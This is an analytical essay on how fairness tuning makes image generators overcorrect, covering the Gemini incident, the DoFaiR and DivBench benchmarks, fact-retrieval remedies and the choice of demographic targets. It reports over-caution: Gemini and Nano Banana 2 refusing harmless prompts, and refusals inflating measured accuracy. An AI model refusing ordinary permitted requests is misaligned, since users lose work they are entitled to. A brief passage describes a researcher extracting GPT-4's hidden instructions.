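Evaluations should report results separately for each group and prompt. Suppose a model is given 40 prompts that each ask for a man in a different occupation. It always draws a man for 39 of them, but always draws a woman for "a male nurse". Its average accuracy would be 97.5%, which looks like a small error rate across all the prompts, although the model gets one prompt wrong every time.

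For named people, the test should compare likeness scores before and after tuning, using several photographs of each person and prompts that produce a clear view of the face. It should also include enough people from each group to score each group separately. Race tuning might weaken the likeness of white celebrities most, because it pushes the model away from white faces, and an average over all celebrities could hide that.

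## Can a system tell when history or role fixes who should appear?

The prompt "a male nurse" specifies the gender, but people need to know some history to tell who belongs in a picture of "the Pope" or "the founding fathers of the United States". A system that varies gender or race needs similar knowledge, or it will vary them in these pictures too.

### The Gemini incident

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people. TRT World reported that within three weeks, users were sharing images of a Black woman as an American founding father and of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google then stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

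A senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), gave the company's explanation a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce a range of people. Raghavan wrote that the tuning meant to produce that range "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan added that users who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog", or people in a particular historical setting should get what they ask for.

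Google did not disclose the mechanism. Raghavan wrote only that the company had "tuned" the feature, which it had built on the Imagen 2 generator. That could mean changing Imagen's weights, training the chatbot to write more varied prompts, or giving it new instructions. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024) called it a "fine-tuning" error, which is more specific than Google's wording. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the images. The incident shows that a released product overcorrected badly enough for its maker to withdraw it, but because the mechanism is unknown, it is not evidence about the fine-tuning losses described earlier.

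An instruction to the chatbot could have done this without any change to the generator. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the researcher Derek Leben extracted such instructions from OpenAI's GPT-4 in December 2023. The instructions required the model to specify gender and ancestry when it described people for the image generator, and to give several ancestries equal probability. A month later, the instructions no longer included this rule. If applied without exceptions, such a rule would give the founding fathers a range of ancestries.

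### What a diversity instruction does to historical groups

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the effect of such instructions with a benchmark called DoFaiR. They built it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, proposed historical events from different periods and cultures, with three kinds of participant for each event.
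2. A program searched Wikipedia for passages about who took part.
3. GPT-4o read those passages and labelled the racial or gender groups involved, and the largest group among them.
4. The researchers cleaned and resampled the results, which left 756 pairs of an event and a role, 600 for race and 156 for gender.

Two people checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

Wan and colleagues turned each entry into a request for the faces of representative people in that role, then gave the requests to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and to Stable Diffusion 2. They used the plain request and two versions with a diversity instruction. One version added that the people should come "from diverse racial groups". The other added, in effect, that anyone can hold the role, whatever their skin colour or race. The gender versions used matching wording. The FairFace classifier then sorted every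 face into one of seven racial categories and one of two genders.

Two of the four measures matter most here:

accuracy on groups involved = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly absent) ÷ all possible groups

excess diversity = (groups shown − groups in the historical record) ÷ all possible groups

Suppose the record contains only white people and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture gets five of the seven categories right, so accuracy is 71%. It shows two extra groups, so excess diversity is 2/7, or 29%. The other two measures are an F1 score for the same groups and the accuracy of the largest group. The F1 score moved in the same direction as accuracy.

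The table shows the results for race in DALL-E 3. The last two columns are converted from the two measures, since the errors in an image add up to 7 × (1 − accuracy) and their difference is 7 × excess diversity.

| Request | Accuracy on groups involved | Excess diversity | Groups wrongly shown per image | Groups wrongly missing per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.90% | 18.98% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
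| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.63% | 28.44% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "Anyone can hold the role" | 56.39% | 31.01% | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Either instruction raised the average number of wrong racial groups per image by roughly 0.6 or 0.7, but the images also left out slightly fewer groups that belonged there. Stable Diffusion 2 responded less, perhaps because it follows instructions less closely. Its accuracy fell from 63.70% to 60.79% or 58.56%, depending on the instruction.

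Accuracy often fell when diversity rose, but not always. Across the two instructions, the number of racial groups rose in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases.

The plain request already produced too many groups. Classifier error is one likely reason. If FairFace mislabelled one face in ten, a picture of ten white delegates would have a 65% chance of appearing to include someone from another group. OpenAI's own rewriting of prompts may also have contributed. Popular AI describes a developer's January 2024 complaint that DALL-E 3's interface had turned a request about children making pizza into one for Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern children. Wan and colleagues did not separate these causes, so the difference between the results for the plain and instructed requests is more informative than either result alone.

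DALL-E 3 scored 77.38% for accuracy on the largest group with the plain requests, but that is far from getting three in four images right. If one group dominates both the historical record and the picture, a picture with the wrong group still gets five of the seven categories right, for a score of 71%.

Wan and colleagues report that the instructions raised excess diversity by an average of 181.66%, a figure that should also be read with caution. It is the mean of four relative increases for DALL-E 3: 50% and 63% for race, and two above 300% for gender. The gender increases are so large because excess gender diversity started at only 5.22% and rose to about 21%. One of the gender results is identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The other instruction gave nearly the same excess, so the direction of the result is probably right.

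### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues next tried to keep the diversity instruction without making historical images less accurate. Asking a language model to think step by step before writing the image prompt brought race accuracy back to about the level of the plain request, but did not improve gender accuracy. In some cases the model correctly inferred that only men had taken part, but still generated a plan to include women because of the diversity instruction.

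Their own method, fact-augmented intervention, gives the language model the more specific task of establishing who took part and adding that information to the image prompt. One version relies on the model's memory, and the other uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

| DALL-E 3, race | Accuracy on groups involved | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.90% | 18.98% |
| First instruction, facts from memory | 66.09% | 21.95% |
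| First instruction, retrieved facts | 68.55% | 14.95% |
| Second instruction, facts from memory | 60.89% | 26.28% |
| Second instruction, retrieved facts | 69.46% | 14.40% |

With retrieved facts, the images were more accurate than those from the plain request, even though the diversity instruction was still there. Memory was less dependable, recovering most of the accuracy lost to one instruction but only about half of that lost to the other.

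But the retrieved version had an advantage because it searched Wikipedia with the same procedure that had produced the benchmark's labels. If that procedure led GPT-4o to mislabel an event, it could introduce the same error into the image prompt, and the benchmark would count the resulting picture as correct. Since the human check found only about 7% of labels wrong, this can't explain the whole improvement, but it does make the comparison with memory less fair. A better test would take its labels from historians or from books that the remedy doesn't use.

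Excess diversity is also a signed average, so too many groups in one image can cancel out too few in another. For gender, retrieved facts reduced it to 0.94% under the second instruction, but accuracy was only 79.25%. Converting the two figures as before gives 0.22 genders wrongly shown and 0.20 wrongly missing per image, so errors were still common but nearly cancelled out in the average.

The remedy also requires a generator that can use a long prompt. Stable Diffusion 2 did not produce meaningful images from the longer text, so Wan and colleagues tested the remedy only on DALL-E 3. Because every entry in DoFaiR is historical, the results don't show how the same system would treat a prompt like "a doctor". A language model that looks up who usually does a job might well fill in the majority group and undo the balancing.

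### Testing both errors together

A fair test needs prompts that leave gender and race open as well as prompts that fix one of them, since a system can avoid every historical error by never varying who appears. Friedrich and colleagues built DivBench for this purpose and used it to compare nine generators. It has 60 entries, with 100 images for each. Twenty entries, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave gender and race open, twenty fix gender, and twenty fix race.

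They treat an attribute as fixed if it is part of a word's meaning, as with "actress", if an institution's rules require it, as with the pope, or if the historical record shows no exceptions, as with US presidents, who have all been men. To check the historical record, they sometimes queried Wikidata, an open database, which lists only men as kings of France.

A vision-language model called Llava classified the images into two genders and four racial categories. The scores are:

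precision = correct groups shown ÷ all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown ÷ all groups that should appear

Low precision means over-diversification and low recall means too little variety. Both formulas count groups and not images, and Friedrich and colleagues state no minimum share that a group must reach before it counts. Read literally, the formulas make a single image very powerful:

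| Prompt | 100 images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | 100 men | 1 | 1 |
| Pope | 99 men, 1 woman | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pope | 50 men, 50 women | 0.5 | 1 |
| CEO | 100 men | 1 | 0.5 |
| CEO | 99 men, 1 woman | 1 | 1 |
| CEO | 50 men, 50 women | 1 | 1 |

One woman among the popes lowers the score as much as fifty would, while one woman among the chief executives is enough for a full score. The woman among the popes could also be a classification error. If Llava mislabelled 1% of faces, 63% of the batches for "pope" would include at least one apparent woman. Firefly's low precision could therefore mean anything from an occasional stray image to an even split. The other generators' low recall is harder to dismiss, because under this reading it means that whole groups were missing from 100 images.

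Firefly still had the best F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. A developer who considers one image of a female pope worse than a hundred images of male chief executives would rank the generators differently.

Friedrich and colleagues then tried three interventions on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest, the random steering already described, ignores the prompt's subject. It raised variety but lowered precision. The other two first use Llama 3, a language model, to fill in the possible genders and racial backgrounds in a sentence about the subject's face. The program runs Llama several times and takes a majority vote. If the result is both genders for "CEO" but only "male" for "pope", the program varies gender for CEOs but not for popes.

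It can apply that decision in two ways. Context-aware Fair Diffusion leaves the prompt alone and steers only the open attributes during sampling. Prompt rewriting adds the chosen attributes to the text. Both methods improved precision and recall over unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5, and rewriting scored highest on both measures. Rewriting's advantage makes sense because it states attributes that the prompt only implied, and Friedrich and colleagues noticed that generators handle "firewoman", which states the gender, better than "pope", which implies it.

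Friedrich and colleagues write that guidance and fine-tuning methods both tend to over-diversify, and they cite Shen and colleagues as an example of fine-tuning. But they test only steering and prompt rewriting, not fine-tuning. The claim about fine-tuning is plausible because Shen and colleagues' loss has no term that protects prompts like "pope". It could easily be checked by running the 60 prompts through a fine-tuned model.

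### Can the prompt's embedding supply the context?

FairImagen, Fu and colleagues' projection method, does not use a language model. When they tested it on "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", the images still showed mostly men. Writing a demographic group into each prompt by hand, their strongest method for balancing occupations, produced some women for all kinds of prompt, including these.

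Fu and colleagues conclude that FairImagen adapts to the prompt's intent, but it may keep popes male because its correction is weaker. It balances occupations less than the handwritten prompts do, and a weaker correction would also change the pope's gender less often. FairImagen also applies the same projection to "the Pope" as to "a CEO". The pope stays male if enough gender information survives the projection, which depends on what the text encoder learned, not on who may hold the office.

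A strong association in the embedding can be a stereotype. In Gupta and Brown's audit, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew only men as programmers, just as it should draw only men as popes. A system that leaves the generator's strongest gender associations alone would preserve the stereotype along with the correct result. EquiSteer's gate could make the same mistake, since it measures how strongly a gender signal appears early in sampling. To distinguish programmers from popes, a system needs information from outside the generator, such as the rules of the office or a list of its holders.

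### What leading generators did in 2026

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led a widely used ranking of image generators in September 2026, and Google's Nano Banana 2 came fifth, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude*. How either model treats historical prompts is poorly documented.

OpenAI published a result for an earlier system in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which describes a test with prompts such as "The founding fathers", where the company expected no variation. The people shown had the expected attributes 92% of the time with DALL-E 3 and 97% with GPT-4o's image generator. OpenAI did not say how many prompts it used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. DALL-E 3's 92% is far above its accuracy in DoFaiR, but the founding fathers are much more famous than most of DoFaiR's groups, and the two tests count errors differently.

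The same document shows that little variety remained in images for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor". The new generator made 79% of the people in these images male and 67% white. For 54% of these prompts, all 20 images showed the same gender. The new generator was autoregressive, meaning that it built an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, so the 97% figure is not direct evidence about diffusion models.

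OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web before generating an image. This resembles Wan and colleagues' use of retrieved facts and could plausibly help with obscure events. But the card and the later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report tests of prohibited content and dangerous capabilities, with no figures on demographics or historical accuracy. OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*.

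Outside researchers have mostly tested neutral prompts, for which the generators tend to produce too little demographic variety. Balestri asked for a person in four ways and classified 95.9% of the people from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 96.9% of those from GPT Image 1.5 as white. Gender depended on the wording, with GPT Image 1.5 drawing 99.2% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone".

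*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared images from three generators with United States census data, using 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, with 100 images of each. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo or FLUX Schnell did. Imagen 4 Fast is a cheap, fast version, so Google's best models may behave differently. Still, its error was in the opposite direction from that of the Gemini images of 2024.

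*EmergencyBias* (2026) scored seven image generators on how much they skewed gender, age and skin tone in emergency scenes, with lower scores meaning less skew. A newer Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (the model behind Nano Banana 2), had the lowest score at 17.55, compared with 24.63 for GPT Image 1.5 and 37.12 for an open version of Qwen-Image.

Dai and colleagues got no image from Nano Banana 2 for 21.2% of their requests, and for 44.0% of those about race. GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3%. The refused prompts included "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", which contains no slur, sex or violence. This looks like the over-caution that Raghavan described in 2024, though the cause could be different. The prompts came from collections designed to bring out stereotypes, so the refusal rate for ordinary requests is probably lower.

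Refusals can also make a generator look more accurate. Suppose it receives 100 historical prompts, refuses 40 and gets 57 of the other 60 right. Its accuracy is 95% if we exclude the refusals, but it produced a correct image for only 57 of the 100 prompts. A historical benchmark should report refusals alongside both kinds of error.

The more recent evidence on Firefly, the generator that over-diversified in DivBench, is anecdotal. Popular AI quotes a September 2025 complaint from a user who wanted historical illustrations and got unwanted mixtures of people despite explicit instructions. A community expert on Adobe's forum reported similar experiences. These reports suggest the problem had not gone away, but they don't show how common it was.

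### When the historical check is wrong

Any remedy that relies on a language model is subject to the model's mistakes about history. SciTechDaily's *AI Is Rewriting History* describes a study in which Matthew Magnani and Jon Clindaniel asked DALL-E 3 for scenes of Neanderthal life, running each of four prompts 100 times. Some of the prompts explicitly asked for scientific accuracy. The images showed Neanderthals as stooped and ape-like, an idea more than a century old, and left out women and children. The accompanying stories, written by GPT-3.5, also relied on outdated science.

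A context check built on such a model could wrongly classify a Neanderthal camp as all male and switch off the gender balancing that might have put women in the picture. The majority vote in Friedrich and colleagues' method would not help, because a model that learned the outdated view would repeat it in most of its answers. Retrieval can supply newer sources, provided the search finds them and the model reads them correctly.

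Some prompts have no clear correct label. DivBench lists "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, which is probably a mistake, since people of every race have won medals. It lists "witch" among those with a fixed gender, but courts also tried men for witchcraft. "Sumo wrestler" is in the open category, even though professional sumo admits only men. Each category has 20 entries, so a single doubtful label affects 5% of the category. A generator that correctly showed Olympic medallists of different races would get a lower precision score.

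A rule determines who can be pope and a list records who held the French throne, but there is no complete list of medieval blacksmiths. It is defensible to show them as mostly male, but not every smith has to be a man. *Synthetic History* (2025) allows for this by comparing the people in 30,000 images from three diffusion models, showing everyday activities in different periods, with proportions that a language model estimated to be historically plausible. This suits blacksmiths better than a yes-or-no label does. However, the proportions are still a language model's estimates, and if a developer used the same model to rewrite prompts, the comparison would not be an independent check.

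History doesn't fix who should appear in fiction. A fantasy novel may have a female pope, and a film about Vikings may cast anyone. A prompt such as "a Viking queen in a space opera" uses a historical word, but the image needn't be historically accurate. DoFaiR contains only real events, and DivBench gives most of its subjects as bare nouns, so neither tests whether a system can tell a documentary illustration from a novel's cover. Llama would complete the sentence about "the face of a Viking" the same way for both unless the program also gave it the rest of the prompt.

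Users can also depart from history on purpose. In the musical *Hamilton*, actors of colour play the founding fathers, and someone designing a poster for a production would want the image to reflect that casting. OpenAI's stated policy handles this case well, since it says the generator should follow any attribute the user specifies, even if the result is historically inaccurate. The historical check then applies only to attributes the user left open, and balancing applies only to those not fixed by either the user or history.

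To follow that order, the system must distinguish the user's words from the developer's. In DoFaiR, the words "from diverse racial groups" stand in for an instruction that a developer adds without being asked, so overriding them is correct. If a user typed the same words, overriding them would defeat the request. The language model can't distinguish the two cases once the program merges everything into a single prompt. The system would have to give the model the user's text and the developer's instruction separately, and show the user the rewritten prompt before generating an image.

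## Which target should a model aim for, and who should choose it?

When neither the prompt nor history determines who should appear, someone has to choose the mix of people the model should aim for. Most fairness studies use equal shares. Under a different target, some results they count as successes would be overcorrections, and some they count as overcorrections would be shortfalls.

### One result, four targets

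For the prompt "a photo of a manager", US employment figures and Stable Diffusion's training images suggest very different shares of women. Women made up 40.5% of people in management occupations in the United States in 2022, according to the official labour table *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned a manager and found that only 13% showed women.

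Suppose a fairness method brings the share of women among generated managers to 45%.

| Target | Women | A result of 45% is |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the training images | 13% | 32 points too high |
| Share in the workforce | 40.5% | 4.5 points too high |
| Equal shares | 50% | 5 points too low |
| A user's request for mostly women | 75% | 30 points too low |

A small test can't show which of the two middle targets a model meets. With 100 images, the standard deviation is about 5 points, so a result of 45% is compatible with both. With 400 images, it falls to 2.5 points, and 45% starts to look unlikely under either.

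The wording of the prompt also affects how much correction a target requires. Before any tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated women in 7.8% of images for "a portrait photo of a manager" and in 42.8% for "a photo of a manager at work". A fixed correction strong enough to raise the first figure to the workforce share would raise the second far above it.

### Equal shares

An equal target needs no data about the occupation, so anyone can check it by counting images. It also directly counters stereotypes. Clemmer, Ding and Feng's *PreciseDebias* describes a girl who searches for "CEO", sees mostly men and concludes that the job is only for men.

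That example is a good argument for showing some women, but not for choosing 50% over 40.5%. In a set of ten managers, the chance of seeing no women is 25% at the training share, 0.6% at the workforce share and 0.1% at an equal split. An equal split makes more difference in occupations with few women. Women were 22% of American programmers in 2023, and at that share about one in 12 sets of ten would show only men.

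Critics can object that equal shares misrepresent who holds the job. If half of all generated managers are women, viewers may conclude that women no longer face barriers to promotion. Defenders can reply that someone who asks for a photo of a manager wants an illustration rather than an accurate picture of the workforce. This is convincing for a single picture, but it weakens the original case for balancing, because stereotyped images also do less harm if viewers draw no conclusions about the world from them. Defenders of equal shares need a more specific claim, for example that seeing women as managers changes what girls aspire to, even when they know the real figures.

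### Workforce shares

A workforce target has a factual basis and often requires a smaller change than an equal split. Clemmer and colleagues cite a test in which DALL-E drew 2.35 men for every woman when asked for a doctor, compared with 1.78 in reality. Women therefore made up about 30% of the doctors it drew, compared with 36% of real doctors. Matching reality would take six more women in every 100 images, while an equal split would take 20.

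Clemmer and colleagues built PreciseDebias to meet targets of this kind. It trains a language model to add a group to a neutral prompt and leaves the image generator alone:

1. The language model rewrites a set of neutral prompts many times, and a program counts how often each group appears.
2. For each group, the program subtracts that share from the target.
3. If the group is below its target, the language model trains on more examples that name it. A larger gap means a higher learning rate.
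4. The program repeats the process until every gap is below a threshold.

The training can only push towards a group, so a group that overshoots its target comes back down only because others have then fallen short and receive more training. Of 4,487 generated images, 97.6% showed the ethnic group that the rewritten prompt named.

The main objection to a workforce target is that it copies the results of past exclusion. If employers have kept women out of management, the generator will keep showing fewer women as managers. One reply is that meeting the target would still be an improvement, because generators often exaggerate the real imbalance. A developer could also treat the workforce share as a minimum, which would prevent the exaggeration without holding women at 40.5%. The developer would then need a separate upper limit to define overcorrection.

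The workforce share also depends on subjective choices. In the same official table, women hold 40.5% of management jobs, 44.8% when business and financial jobs are included, and 51.5% when professional jobs are included as well. The target for "manager" could therefore be below an equal split or slightly above it, depending on the row. The figures are for the United States, but the user could be anywhere. They also need regular updates, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that its 2025 data are not strictly comparable with earlier years.

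Even a target that looks specific to an occupation may not be. In one example, Clemmer and colleagues set the share of Black nurses at 12.6%, which was also Black workers' share of all American employment in 2022. If the number came from there, it describes the whole workforce rather than nurses.

### Equal shares of how many groups?

For race, even an equal target depends on how the categories are chosen. Shen and colleagues used four classes merged from seven categories, so each class gets 25% rather than about 14%. *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used nine categories, so an equal share was about 11%.

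The table shows what these choices mean for Black people. The 2025 employment figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries*.

| Way of setting the target | Target for Black people |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of four classes | 25% |
| Equal shares of seven categories | 14.3% |
| Equal shares of nine categories | 11.1% |
| US employment outside farming, 2025 | 12.9% |
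| US management occupations, 2022 | 9.0% |

A model that depicted 13% of managers as Black would fall 12 percentage points short of the first target, roughly meet the second and fourth, and exceed the other two. Shen and colleagues merged the categories to suit their classifiers, which raised the target for Black people from 14% to 25%.

The disparity score also depends on the categories. A model that drew all seven groups equally often would score zero across those groups but 0.17 across the four merged classes.

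Clemmer and colleagues argue that equal shares for every ethnicity are not feasible because there are too many ethnicities. This is a fair objection to a universal list, but a workforce target needs a list too, and the official one has overlapping categories. Hispanic people may be of any race, so the 2025 shares for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers add up to about 116%. A generator can't match all four shares if each image counts towards only one group, as it did in Clemmer and colleagues' tests.

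Balancing race doesn't guarantee a range of skin tones. When Bonna and colleagues gave their system a list of nine races, it produced only medium-brown skin in a test of 50 images.

### The training data as a baseline

Another way to judge a model is to ask whether it exaggerates the skew in its own training data. Seshadri and colleagues measure this as

amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

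For the prompt "a photo of the face of a manager", 20.6% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated were women. That is 29.4 points from an even split, compared with 37 points in the training images, so the generated managers were 7.6 points less skewed. Across 62 occupations and four prompts, however, the model appeared to amplify the skew by 12.57 points on average.

Most of this apparent amplification comes from comparing the model's output with all the training images for a job. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. A neutral prompt resembles the captions that omit gender, whose images are more stereotyped. In an illustration from Seshadri and colleagues, women make up 25% of all engineers in the training images but only 10% of those whose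 captions omit gender. A model that draws 10% women is reproducing what it learned from captions like the prompt, even though it seems to amplify the skew when compared with the full 25%.

The measured amplification shrank as the texts became more alike:

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Every caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
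| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is so low partly because many captions state a gender and the model follows them. For captions that don't state a gender, the figure was 2.05.

These averages exclude occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other. For example, women made up 30.2% of surgeons in the training images but 82.5% of those generated for two of the four prompts. A model can therefore have low average amplification and still reverse the majority in some occupations, even if nobody has tuned it for fairness.

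Comparing a model's output with its training data helps locate the source of a skew. If the model closely reproduces its data, changing the data may be the best remedy, while strong amplification would suggest a problem in training or sampling. But the training share is a poor target because it reflects which pictures people put online and how they captioned them, and developers use fairness tuning to move away from it. By that standard, raising women from 13% to 40.5% of managers would count as a huge overcorrection. Seshadri and colleagues, who don't propose the training share as a target, note that even preserving the skew in the data may be undesirable, and that comparisons with training data and with the real world answer different questions.

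### Shares set by the user

A user may have a good reason to want a different demographic mix. An advertisement encouraging women to apply for management jobs might show mostly women, and an illustration of a 1950s boardroom might show only men for historical accuracy. Several systems let users enter each group's share directly.

Bonna and colleagues designed DebiasPI for a news editor who can't retrain the generator. The editor sets a quota of images for each group, and the program subtracts one from a group's quota each time that group appears. When the quota reaches zero, the program instructs DALL-E 3 to stop choosing that group. This prevents overshoot as long as the program correctly records which groups appeared.

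In a test with 50 images and a target of 90% women, the system produced 45 images of women and 5 of men. The running count seems to matter, since DALL-E 3 drew 44% women in 200 images when the prompt only asked for equal shares. But small batches limit how precise a target can be. A request for 90% white people produced 40 in 50 images, or 80%, although the paper describes the target as met exactly. The request left five images for eight other groups, so showing each group even once would have missed the target.

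The order of the images also matters. DALL-E 3 follows its default tendencies until a group reaches its quota. In one run, all six Black people allowed by the target had appeared by the 35th image, and none appeared after that. An editor who looks only at the first ten images may not see the requested mix. Splitting the run into smaller batches, each with the same target, reduces this problem.

Fine-tuning can also aim for unequal shares, but then whoever trains the model chooses the target for everyone who uses it. Shen and colleagues set a target of 75% young and 25% old people, and their model produced 24.8% old people on average. The share varied between occupations with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so 16% or 34% for a single prompt would not be unusual. With 60 images per prompt, chance alone would give a standard deviation of less than 6 points.

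Shen and colleagues chose this mix to show that their method could handle a target other than an equal split, and they don't argue that it is the right one. They applied it to every occupation, including "senator". Almost all United States senators are over 40, so a model that depicted three-quarters of senators as younger than that would hit its target but badly misrepresent the Senate.

Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025), in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*, let people adjust the mix after seeing the first results. A user who asks for doctors and adds the attribute "ethnicity" goes through four steps:

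1. A language model suggests categories, which the user can edit.
2. CLIP labels each image, and a bar chart shows the share of each category.
3. The user moves sliders to set new shares.
4. The program draws a category at random for each new image according to those shares and adds it to the prompt.

Twenty people tried the system. Some had to illustrate a children's book with 75% female doctors and equal numbers of Black, Asian and white doctors. Across all the tasks, participants came closer to the required mix when they were given exact shares than when the task was open-ended. They also produced more varied images with the sliders than by rewriting prompts, and two participants deliberately reduced the stereotypical groups to compensate for the usual pictures.

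People who were given control still left some choices to the language model. In an earlier test with eight people, some had no clear goal for what to vary. In the larger study, when the task didn't prescribe category labels, participants kept 86% of those the model suggested. The model therefore largely decided which groups could receive a share, and the four-class and seven-class targets show that this decision can change the result a great deal.

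The bar chart can also lead a user to overcorrect. One participant in the early test wanted colourful frogs, but the chart kept showing most of them as green, perhaps because CLIP was reacting to the grass. The participant kept cutting the share of green frogs, although most of them no longer looked green. The same could happen with gender or race if the classifier mislabelled faces. When Michelessa and colleagues checked 12 attributes by hand, poor labelling made the chart less accurate but had no clear effect on how well the images matched the requested mix. A user who trusted the chart might therefore have corrected images that already matched the request.

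The most serious problem with letting users choose the target is that most will type "a photo of a manager" and accept whatever appears, so the developer still has to choose a default. A user could also request images of a company with no Black employees, which may be legitimate for a film about segregation but harmful in a recruitment brochure. The requested demographic shares are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell the two apart. User control works best as a way to override the default.

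### What people prefer

A developer might try to choose the default by asking people which images they like. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in the United States and showed each of them nine pairs of image sets. In each pair, one set came from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a manager", and the other came from a version of the prompt that GPT-4o had rewritten to avoid stereotypes. The images were generated with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core.

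In the 153 comparisons, people chose the revised image 47% of the time, the original 43% and neither 10%. The difference, 72 choices against 66, could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people in general prefer either one.

The interviews help explain the split. Participants said they wanted diversity, but they often pictured stereotypes beforehand, such as a scientist in a white coat and huge glasses. One participant thought at first that pictures of light-skinned women with Western features matched the prompt "a beautiful person", but preferred a more varied set after seeing it. A poll taken before people have seen the alternatives would therefore partly measure what they are used to.

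The comparison doesn't isolate demographics, because the rewriting changed whole scenes. "A Bangladeshi person" became a confident, smartly dressed person in a modern city. Participants may have been reacting to the clothes, the setting or the loss of local detail. The demographics often stayed the same. The rewritten prompt for "a dietitian" still produced only women, and the one for "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar.

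Barve and colleagues report that using GPT-4o to rewrite prompts cut their stereotype score by 69% for occupations. The score is the share of questions, about things such as gender, clothing and background, for which GPT-4o found a stereotype in the images, so it can fall a lot without any change in who appears in them. GPT-4o was also judging the results of its own rewriting, but the researchers' judgments agreed with its labels about 88% of the time, which makes the fall more credible. Still, people evidently care about more than this score.

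The sample is also too small and unusual to represent the public. The researchers recruited through Reddit and selected 17 participants for variety, of whom nine were Black, six Asian and two white. A larger survey could measure preferences better, but a majority might still prefer images that misrepresent a minority, so we can't judge fairness by popularity alone.

### Setting the default

The developer chooses the default because it controls what happens when a user specifies nothing, but that control doesn't justify choosing alone or in private. Barve and colleagues call for community input, openness about how companies define fairness, and independent audits. Auditors can check for overcorrection only if the company has published its categories and target shares before the test. Otherwise, the company could call a result of 45% women a success by citing whichever target was closest.

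For gender, a developer who finds both equal shares and workforce shares reasonable could accept any result between them. For managers, that range would be 40.5% to 50% women. A model that drew 20% women would fall short of both targets and one that drew 65% would overshoot both, so the developer could reject either result without choosing between the targets. The range is less useful for programmers because it is wider, from about 22% to 50%, and the developer would still have to decide how far the images should depart from the present workforce.
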